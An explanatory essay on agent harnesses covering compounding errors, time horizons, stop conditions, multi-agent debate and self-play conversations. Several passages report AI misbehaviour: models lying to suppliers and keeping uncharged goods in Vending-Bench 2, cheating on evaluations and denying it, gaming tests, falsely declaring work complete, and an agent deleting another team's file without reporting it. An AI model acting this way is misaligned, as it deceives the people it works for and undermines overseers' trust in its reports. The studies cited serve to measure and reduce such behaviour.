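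In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode summarises the failures these files address. Agents tried to build too much in one run and left half-finished code without notes. Agents in later runs saw the existing work and declared the whole project complete. Agents also marked features as done without testing them from start to finish. It is harder for an agent to conclude that the work is over when a list still shows forty failing features, though the list doesn't help if the agent has marked features as passing too early.

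How much of this a harness needs depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too soon as it approached its context limit, a habit some people call "context anxiety". Anthropic added resets to its harness to prevent this. It now cites those resets as an example of an assumption that went out of date with the next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5.

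## How errors build up and what makes a loop stop

However well a harness handles the history, every extra step in a run is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors are independent of each other and nothing repairs them, the whole run succeeds with probability

```
P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ
```

Setting this to one half and solving for *n* gives

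```
n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − p)
```

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that the whole run succeeds falls to half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes about 693 steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for longer and shorter runs at 99% per step. A run of 10 steps succeeds 90.4% of the time, a run of 100 steps 36.6%, and a run of 1,000 steps 0.004%.

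In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. An improvement from 98% to 99% looks small on a single-step test, but it doubles the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error, from 34 to 69.

### Testing the two assumptions

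Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried a close relative of this formula on real results. The data came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, which had timed people on software and research-engineering tasks and then given the same tasks to agents. Ord counted minutes of human work instead of steps and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. That gives every agent a half-life *T*, and on a task that takes a person *t* minutes

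```
P(success) = 2^(−t/T)
```

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern fitted METR's data well. Ord took the fit as a hint that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, but left open whether other kinds of task behave the same way.

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". It also cites Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve:

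```
P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)
```

Here *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls with time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

An older METR result is also consistent with this. If the failure rate were constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time should be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a ratio of four to six, which corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

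But the failure rate can fall in pooled results even when no single run gets safer. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half have 10%. The average starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is about 2.2%, although no task has become easier. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes this objection, and Ord himself had mentioned it in a 2025 footnote. It seems to rule out reading κ as a description of what happens within a run.

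Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge a long task required, so the models only had to carry out the plan. The models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The length of the context alone didn't explain the increase. Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but letting the models think before answering reduced it.

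So errors are not independent. For a task that one error ruins, pⁿ still holds, because it is the probability of a run with no errors, and such a run has no earlier mistakes to self-condition on. Self-conditioning hurts runs that could still have recovered from a mistake, which is another reason to restart with a clean context after one.

Other measurements differ on how the failure rate changes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making production decisions, found that the rate rises as runs get longer, and that performance could collapse within sixteen steps when the agent directed itself. It reports a mean reliability of 61% per step. If every step had that reliability, the chance of getting through eight steps without a failure would be 2%, but the paper projects 42%. Presumably the 42% averages over reliable and unreliable cases, mixing them as METR's pooled tasks do.

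*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the simple picture for mechanical work. One of its tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers gave the models an explicit rule for every move and shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as would be expected if small random errors were accumulating. This is good evidence against an earlier study's suggestion that reasoning itself collapses on long versions of the puzzle.

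### What checking does to the sum

The other assumption, that nothing repairs errors, is false for an agent that runs tests. If a check catches a share *c* of the errors and the model then fixes them, the error rate per step falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*). A check that catches nine errors in ten therefore raises accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, and the run length at which success and failure are equally likely rises from 69 steps to 693.

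Models have become better at correcting their mistakes. For a 2025 paper, METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes, while an older GPT-4 repeated the action that hadn't worked. The agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback, where a mistake produces no error message.

Voting can catch errors without a test. Three instances do the same step, and the harness takes the answer that at least two of them give. The result is wrong only if two or three are wrong, so with an error rate *e* of 1%

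```
e₃ = 3e²(1 − e) + e³
   = 0.000297 + 0.000001
   = 0.000298, or about 0.03%
```

Making three times as many calls increases the length of run that has an even chance of succeeding from 69 steps to about 2,300. Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent company Lyzr, calculate that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to about 0.1%.

All of this depends on the voters making different mistakes. Patel and colleagues assume that they do because each call uses its own random seed, and they also spread the votes over models from different companies. Using different models probably helps more than changing the seed. A new seed changes which token the software samples, but an ambiguous instruction misleads three instances of one model in much the same way. If all three share half of the 1% of mistakes, voting can't remove that half, and the even-odds point falls from 2,300 steps to about 136.

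### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took voting much further. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A single model that got 99.9% of moves right would have less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of finishing without a mistake. To have an even chance, it would have to make fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves.

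MAKER combines three methods. It gives every move to a separate agent, so no agent has a long history to lose track of or old mistakes to copy. It discards any answer that shows warning signs. And it keeps asking for votes on each move until one answer is *k* votes ahead of the others. If only two answers are in play and the votes are independent, the wrong one wins with probability

```
error = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)
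```

If a hypothetical model is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one in 970,000 moves, and the system solves the whole puzzle about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four reduces errors to one in 96 million moves and raises the chance of solving the puzzle to 99%. This takes little extra computation, because the votes mostly agree and each move needs about four calls.

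The puzzle suits the method very well. Each move has one correct answer, so the harness can compare votes exactly. The next agent needs only the position of the disks. A simple rule gives every correct move, so no step is much harder than the others, and anyone can divide the task into moves before it starts. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle immediately, so MAKER demonstrates reliability rather than the ability to solve hard problems.

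Most work lacks these properties. Three agents that fix the same bug may write three different but equally good patches, which a plain vote would count as disagreement. Patel and colleagues group answers by meaning before counting votes. This helps when answers differ only in wording, but the grouping can also go wrong. Even perfect voting on every sentence of a summary won't help if the orchestrator of the morning news program picks an unimportant story.

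### Time horizons in November 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that, as of 20 November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

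The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a human. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

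Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mostly affects the older part of the trend, since leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

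A 50% time horizon is the wrong measure for an unattended job. If the ratio in METR's 2025 paper still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. Under Ord's original assumption of a constant failure rate, the same agent would reach 95% success on two-hour tasks and 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Both lengths would be shorter if the failure rate declined as a task went on.

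Results also depend on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's trend with data from inside two companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models manage internally and 41 times as long as those Google's models manage. Because these estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, the gap is better evidence that real work is messy than that the benchmark is mistaken.

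### A year of selling snacks

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, where they ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each step was easy, but there were a great many of them, and runs went past 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. In some, the model misread the delivery schedule or forgot its orders, and in others it went into a "meltdown" loop about a side issue, from which it rarely recovered.

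These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so Petersson doubts that memory limits caused them. They look more like self-conditioning, in which one misunderstanding in the history leads to the next, although the experiment didn't test for that.

Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model $500 and ranks the models by their account balance after a simulated year. In the September results reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. The older Grok 4.3 had finished with $35. Leading models can evidently now keep a simple business going for a year, though newer models aren't always better at it, since Claude Opus 5.5 ended with less than Claude Opus 5.

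Some of them also lied to make money, and the final balance doesn't separate honest profit from the rest. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so these were not memory errors.

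### Four ways to end a loop

The simulation ends after a year whatever the model does. Most loops need a rule for deciding when the work is done, and each common rule can fail in its own ways:

| Stop condition | Stops too early | Doesn't stop | Invites cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own word | It takes partial work for the whole | It keeps checking finished work | It reports work it hasn't done |
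| An outside test | The test covers only part of the task | The test is broken or impossible to pass | The model changes the test or writes code that fits only the test |
| An evaluator model | The evaluator passes bad work once | The evaluator always finds something to criticise | The model writes a convincing report |
| A limit on turns or money | The limit comes before the end of the work | Someone keeps restarting the run | The model takes a shortcut to finish in time |

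By default, the six-line loop stops when the model says it is finished, which needs no separate check. But the model can be wrong, as when Anthropic's agents saw a half-built project and declared it complete. A worse problem is that models don't reliably admit to taking shortcuts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems or probed the evaluation software to get at the answer. CyberScoop reports that they failed to acknowledge the cheating, and that fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them.

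An outside test doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but the model can learn what the test measures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% of the agents cheated. Hiding some tests and keeping all of them in files the agent can't edit removes the easiest ways to cheat. Incomplete tests can also mislead an honest agent, as they sometimes did with Reflexion.

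When no test exists, for example for a report or a design, a harness can have a second model judge the work, as in Claude Code's goal-based loops. The trouble is that a loop that repeats the work until it passes also repeats the judgement. Suppose the evaluator wrongly passes unfinished work 5% of the time. Over 20 attempts that all fall short, the chance that it lets one through is

```
1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%
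```

Requiring two evaluators to agree would cut this to about 5%, but only if their mistakes are independent. Two instances of the same model may well make the same mistakes. A very strict evaluator causes the opposite problem by sending back finished work, and each needless revision risks spoiling something that was right.

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, also warns that both model judges and human inspectors can be unreliable at spotting cheats. Efroni plants known shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Rejecting a cheat doesn't always prevent it. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the same cheat.

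Of the four ways to stop a loop, only a limit on turns or money guarantees an end, and it applies whether or not the work is done. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a collection of crowdsourced cases of agent misbehaviour, includes a prompt that asks an agent to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks in at most 20 steps. The puzzle takes 255 moves, and the agent can submit up to 25 per step, so it needs at least 11 of its 20 steps. An agent that cautiously submits ten moves at a time would need 26 steps and run out before finishing, even if it made no mistakes.

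How far a loop gets before it reaches a dollar limit depends on the model as well as the task. A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If spending were even through the year, a $200 limit would let Sol finish but stop Astra around the end of March.

It makes sense to use a limit as a backstop for another stop condition and to have the harness record which one ended the run. Without that record, a run that stopped at step 400 because it ran out of money can look exactly like one that finished.

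### Cheating rates in December 2026

The security company Gray Swan publishes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of its figures from early December 2026:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
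| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A stop condition that checked only for free space would have passed this run.

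The spread between models suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. AISI's results fit with this. According to CyberScoop, AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods are responsible instead. So a more capable model won't necessarily be more or less honest about when it has finished.

Even the lowest rate adds up in a loop that starts itself. At 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one cheat passes 50% after 87 runs, which a half-hourly heartbeat completes in less than two days. At 8%, it takes nine runs. The real rate should be much lower for heartbeats, because most of them involve no work for the model to cheat on, but a job that fixes bugs every hour gives the model a chance to cheat on each run.

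## Instances that talk to each other as equals

A loop can also take its next prompt from another instance, just as PARRY and DOCTOR supplied each other's input in 1972. In *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), two instances of GPT-3.5 worked through a task together, with one playing the user.

A person supplies a rough idea and two roles, for example a trading bot, a stock trader and a Python programmer. One model call makes the idea specific: the bot should look for positive or negative comments about a stock on social media and trade on them. The instance playing the trader then gives one instruction at a time, starting with installing the necessary Python libraries, and the instance playing the programmer answers each with a solution. If *Mₜ* is the conversation so far,

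```
instruction:  Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)
solution:     Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)
```

where *U* and *A* are the same model with different standing instructions. People write prompts only at the start.

The conversations went wrong in four ways. Sometimes the instances swapped roles, and the programmer gave instructions that the trader carried out. Sometimes the programmer only repeated the instruction, and sometimes it promised to do something and never did it. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye without end. In a few of these loops, the instances remarked that they were stuck but carried on.

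The swapped roles are not very surprising, since both instances run on a model trained to be an assistant. The endless thanks probably occur because the harness passes on every message and so prompts a reply to each one, including "goodbye".

Li and colleagues put "Never flip roles!" in the prompts and gave the trader a fixed marker for ending the conversation. The harness also stopped the run if the programmer gave an instruction, if the trader gave none for three rounds, or after 40 messages. *MARG* (2024), a system in which several agents review a scientific paper, ran into the same "unending pleasantries". Its harness checks for duplicate messages and tells the agent not to send them again. It also gives agents a set phrase for declining to reply.

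Reports of endless conversations between agents need checking. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. It later turned out that a user had stepped in every few messages to keep them going. The token total was also small, less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat with a full conversation.

People compared CAMEL's solutions with single GPT-3.5 answers on 100 tasks, preferring CAMEL's in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single answer in 10.4%. The comparison is biased in CAMEL's favor because GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote up CAMEL's solutions before the vote, while the single answers came straight from GPT-3.5.

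### Debate, round by round

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave all the instances the same job in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The instances first answer a question independently. The harness then copies the other instances' answers and reasoning into each instance's prompt and asks for an updated answer, repeating this for a set number of rounds.

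In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. Two instances got there like this:

| Round | Instance 1 | Instance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrives at 40 rubies by trial and error; total 225 | 140 rubies and 280 emeralds; total 595 |
| 2 | Accepts 140 rubies but takes 35 off the emeralds; total 560 | Keeps 595 |
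| 3 | Agrees with 595 | Keeps 595 |

With three instances and two rounds, debate did better than a single answer and better than a majority vote among independent answers:

| Correct answers | One instance | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |

Each test had only 100 problems, so in school maths the lead over voting was four problems. The lead in arithmetic is harder to attribute to chance.

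Unlike a vote, debate can also produce an answer that no instance gave at first. Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard how long Carla needs to download a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a minute. Her computer restarts 40% of the way through, the restart takes 20 minutes, and she then has to start the download over. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's response, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 minutes and got the correct answer, 160.

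The instances readily deferred to each other. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. In some debates, the instances agreed on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it, citing their agreement as support.

### Would a vote have done as well?

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several forms of debate with cheaper methods on seven sets of questions, mostly using GPT-3.5. No method did best on all seven sets, and debate did not reliably beat a vote. On medical licensing questions, the best version of Du and colleagues' debate method got 64% right and the best vote got 60%. On a broader set of medical questions, the vote led by 78% to 73%.

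The results depended heavily on how readily the instances agreed. In one design, an "angel" answers, a "devil" objects and a judge decides. This did worse than the angel's first answer alone, because the devil had to object even when the angel was right. Smit and colleagues then added the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". At 90%, the design went from worst to best on the licensing questions, although little debate remains at that setting. More disagreement helped on trick arithmetic questions, where the obvious answer is wrong. A developer would therefore need to know the kind of question before choosing the setting.

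Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two parts of the method. They had five instances answer independently, took a vote, and then measured what further rounds of debate added. These are the average scores on seven tests, with the best of nine debate set-ups for each model:

| Model | One instance | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
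| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. Llama's vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Overall, debate seems to have usually added little to a vote, and sometimes made the results worse.

Choi and colleagues also offer a proof of why debate adds little. They treat an instance's belief as a collection of counts, one for each possible answer. The instance gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. After each round, it adds one count for every answer it has seen. Suppose the right answer has 6 of 10 counts and there are five instances. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the new share is

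```
(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 9/15 = 0.6
```

which is where it started. A lucky round with five right answers raises the share to 11/15, and an unlucky one lowers it, but the average stays put. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

A vote does better than the average instance. If there are only two possible answers and each of five independent instances is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a vote held after one round of debate is right about 67.5% of the time. The debate makes the instances more likely to be right or wrong together, so their errors cancel out less well.

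The proof assumes that instances count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the treasure chest example, the first instance instead adopted 140 after checking it against the question. But the assumption may describe weaker models quite well. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the instances stayed nearly flat from round to round. They also tried having instances keep or adopt the majority's answer, which raised Qwen's debate score to about 76%, still just below the score from a plain vote.

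### The case for debate

Researchers who replied to the proof accept that it is valid but dispute its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside another 2025 proof, by Hu and colleagues, that debate can beat a majority vote under different conditions, so the disagreement is about which conditions real models meet.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed ordinary debate in two ways. They sampled more answers than they needed and started the debate from the most varied ones, which made the right answer more likely to be among them. They also trained the model to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to consider the other instances' scores. If right answers tend to get higher scores, they carry more weight and average accuracy can rise. The combination beat both ordinary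 debate and voting on six sets of questions. It requires extra training, though, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when someone simply connects several chatbots.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give an account of when debate can gain anything:

```
gain over voting = (right answer in the minority) × (share recovered)
                 + (right answer absent)          × (share newly found)
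                 − (vote already right)           × (share spoiled)
```

Suppose that out of 100 questions, the vote gets 75 right, a minority of instances has the right answer to 10, and no instance has it for 15. If debate recovers five of the 10, finds one of the 15 and spoils three of the 75, it gets three more questions right than the vote. If it spoils seven, it gets one fewer right. The same arithmetic applies to a model that revises its own answers, except that in debate another instance may already have the right answer.

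Debate did not help Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, but it did help the newer Qwen3-4B. With compute matched, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight tests with ordinary debate and 71.6% with a vote among 20 answers. As with the average on the other side of the argument, most of this lead comes from one unusual test, a set of 60 questions on moral judgments where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

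*iMAD* (2025) reports that most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, often on questions the single agent had already answered correctly. Voting is the sensible default for short answers that software can compare. Debate is more useful when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, or when the answers are too varied to count.

Researchers may also have judged debate by a poor version of it. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most use much the same design, in which every instance reads every answer word for word and a vote decides the result. According to the review, researchers adopted this design by convention, not because comparisons favoured it. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the goals set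 in the prompts. Instances told to win produced misleading arguments, and those told to agree dropped useful objections. Telling instances to help each other find errors worked better.

### Conversations without a task

Instances in a debate can return to the question they were given, but researchers have also let instances talk with no task. In a self-play conversation, both speakers are instances of the same model.

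Anthropic reported the best-known result in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's abilities and risks. According to Ko and Geiping's summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the instances moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words in more than 90% of self-play conversations. Anthropic called the endpoint a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points. A sample in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with folded-hands emoji, "Namaste" and the words "Perfect stillness" in brackets.

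In the Asterisk interview *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher recalls spending a night reading such transcripts. Basically all of them turned to consciousness almost immediately and then followed the same course.

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview also covers open-ended conversations between instances, but this later model behaved differently. According to *Section 7*, an outside summary of part of that card, the most common theme was uncertainty, in 50% of conversations, rather than consciousness. It also reports that 55% ended in "coherent meta-loops", which presumably means that the instances kept returning to the conversation itself, but in intelligible sentences. The bliss state is therefore not inevitable when two instances of a Claude model talk to each other.

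### Each model's usual ending

Ko and Geiping paired instances of models from several companies, sometimes using the same model twice and sometimes two different models. The pairs discussed 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one instance supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. The researchers used software to convert every reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the remaining numbers mostly reflected how a model talks.

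Self-play conversations started out alike and then diverged, with each model moving toward its own region. This also happened when neither instance had a side to defend. Selected conversations ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them. A separate model scored the style of the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and Grok 4.1 agreed least.

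One of the study's measures is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and Ko and Geiping take values above one as a sign of separation. But for any two sets of points,

```
average squared distance between A and B
    = spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centres)²
```

so the ratio exceeds one even if the two sets lie on top of each other. With equal spreads, complete overlap would give a score of two, and four of the eight models scored below that. The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence that models have characteristic endings.

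When two different models talked, they usually ended up closer together than their self-play endings, by 23.6% on average, but they did not move equally far. The researchers measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual ending, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and all five of its partners moved further towards its usual ending than it moved towards theirs, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was tiny. Its partners also began commenting on the conversation more.

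GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 0.67, and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable. But their table pairs it only with GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company, so it may just be easy for GPT-4o mini to influence. The models also moved in directions unrelated to their partners' usual endings. Knowing how two models behave with copies of themselves therefore gives only a rough idea of how they will behave together.

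### A conversation about shops

In December 2025, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B (*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*). Base models continue a text and have no training as assistants. The researchers gave them an opening sentence and no instructions. Of 50 conversations, 35 fell into repetition within 25 turns. One began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended with a list of places the narrator likes to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office.

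The set-up made this likely. Each reply could have at most 50 tokens, often too few to finish a thought, and each model read only the other's last reply. Once that reply was only one repeated phrase, the next prompt contained nothing else. So the figure of 35 in 50 shouldn't be applied to chatbots that see the whole conversation and can write at length.

### Does each reply exaggerate the last?

Ko and Geiping mention a possible explanation for the bliss state, which they credit to the writer Scott Alexander. A model has a slight tendency towards warmth, and each reply returns the partner's warmth a little stronger. If every reply contains 5% more gratitude than the one before it, 30 replies multiply the gratitude by

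```
1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3
```

If each reply is 5% less effusive than the message it answers, about a fifth of the original effusiveness is left after 30 replies. A difference too small to notice in one reply could therefore determine how a long conversation ends. If replies instead become more effusive, the growth has to stop eventually, and the conversation settles at the level where a reply is as effusive as the message it answers.

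This predicts that the change builds up gradually, and that a partner that tones down the gratitude can prevent it. If one model adds 5% and the other takes away 10%, each exchange multiplies the gratitude by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945, so it fades. That would explain why people who use Claude for ordinary work rarely see the bliss state. It also predicts that other slight tendencies grow in the same way when a model talks to itself.

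The evidence is mixed. The slide from philosophy to gratitude to near silence looks gradual, but according to the Anthropic researcher, the turn to consciousness came almost at once, so explaining that part requires a strong initial tendency rather than a slight one. The influence of partners in mixed conversations fits the idea that the pairing matters. Ko and Geiping's results count against the prediction about other tendencies. They had the models rate their own position on a five-point scale after each turn. Without assigned sides, Grok 4.1 leaned towards supporting the proposals and Claude Haiku slightly against, but neither became steadily more extreme. The conversation about shops can also be explained without exaggeration, since copying the last message is enough to produce it.

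Exaggeration may still explain warmth but not opinions. Researchers could test whether it explains warmth by giving a model messages with different amounts of gratitude and measuring how much its replies contain. If it does, the replies should be warmer than mild messages but no warmer than the most effusive ones.

### Words about bliss

In the transcripts, Claude Opus 4 reliably produced spiritual language when it talked to a copy of itself. Anthropic took the possibility that the model felt something blissful seriously enough to discuss these observations in a chapter on its welfare, but the words are poor evidence of such a feeling. Human writing contains plenty of spiritual language, and a model trained on that writing can produce it with or without any experience.

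Regularly arriving at a state also doesn't show that a model wants to be there. The CAMEL instances that couldn't stop saying goodbye reached that state reliably too, and some wrote that they were stuck. Evidence of a preference would have to come from choices, such as an instance giving up something it normally pursues in order to reach the state. Even that would show only what the model steers towards, not whether it feels anything when it gets there.

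## One instance directing others

In a debate, all the instances have the same job and the harness passes their answers around. An orchestrator instead writes the other instances' prompts. It does this with an ordinary tool call. One of its tools starts a subagent, and the main thing the tool needs is a piece of text. The harness opens an empty history, puts that text in as the task and runs the usual loop. When the subagent finishes, its last message returns to the orchestrator as the tool's result:

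```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's request]
repeat:
    output = orchestrator(history)
    if output starts subagents with prompts p₁, …, pₖ:
        run k new loops at the same time, one for each prompt
        add their last messages r₁, …, rₖ to history
    otherwise: stop; output is the answer
```

A subagent has only the text of its prompt and whatever it finds for itself. If the user mentioned earlier that a report was for hospital staff, the subagent will miss this unless the orchestrator includes it in the prompt. The orchestrator also lacks information when it merges the subagents' results. It reads their conclusions without the pages they are based on, so it can't easily tell a well-supported finding from a guess.

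In exchange, the system rereads much less. Under the earlier formula, one agent that takes 400 steps of 1,000 tokens reads 80.2 million tokens. Four subagents that take 100 steps each read 20.2 million between them, and none of them needs a context window larger than about 100,000 tokens.

### Job titles for instances

The first popular multi-agent frameworks appeared in 2023 and borrowed their structure from human organisations. In ChatDev, instances with titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester worked through the phases of a software project by talking in pairs. In MetaGPT, a product manager instance wrote requirements, an architect turned them into a design, and engineers wrote code from it. Microsoft's AutoGen, a more general library for connecting agents, could run a group chat in which a manager instance picked the next speaker.

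In ChatDev and MetaGPT, the developers largely fixed the roles and their order, so a request for a chess game went through much the same sequence of roles as a request for a calculator. Both systems are therefore closer to chains than to the newer systems, in which the orchestrator decides for each request how many subagents to start and what each should do.

### Anthropic's research system

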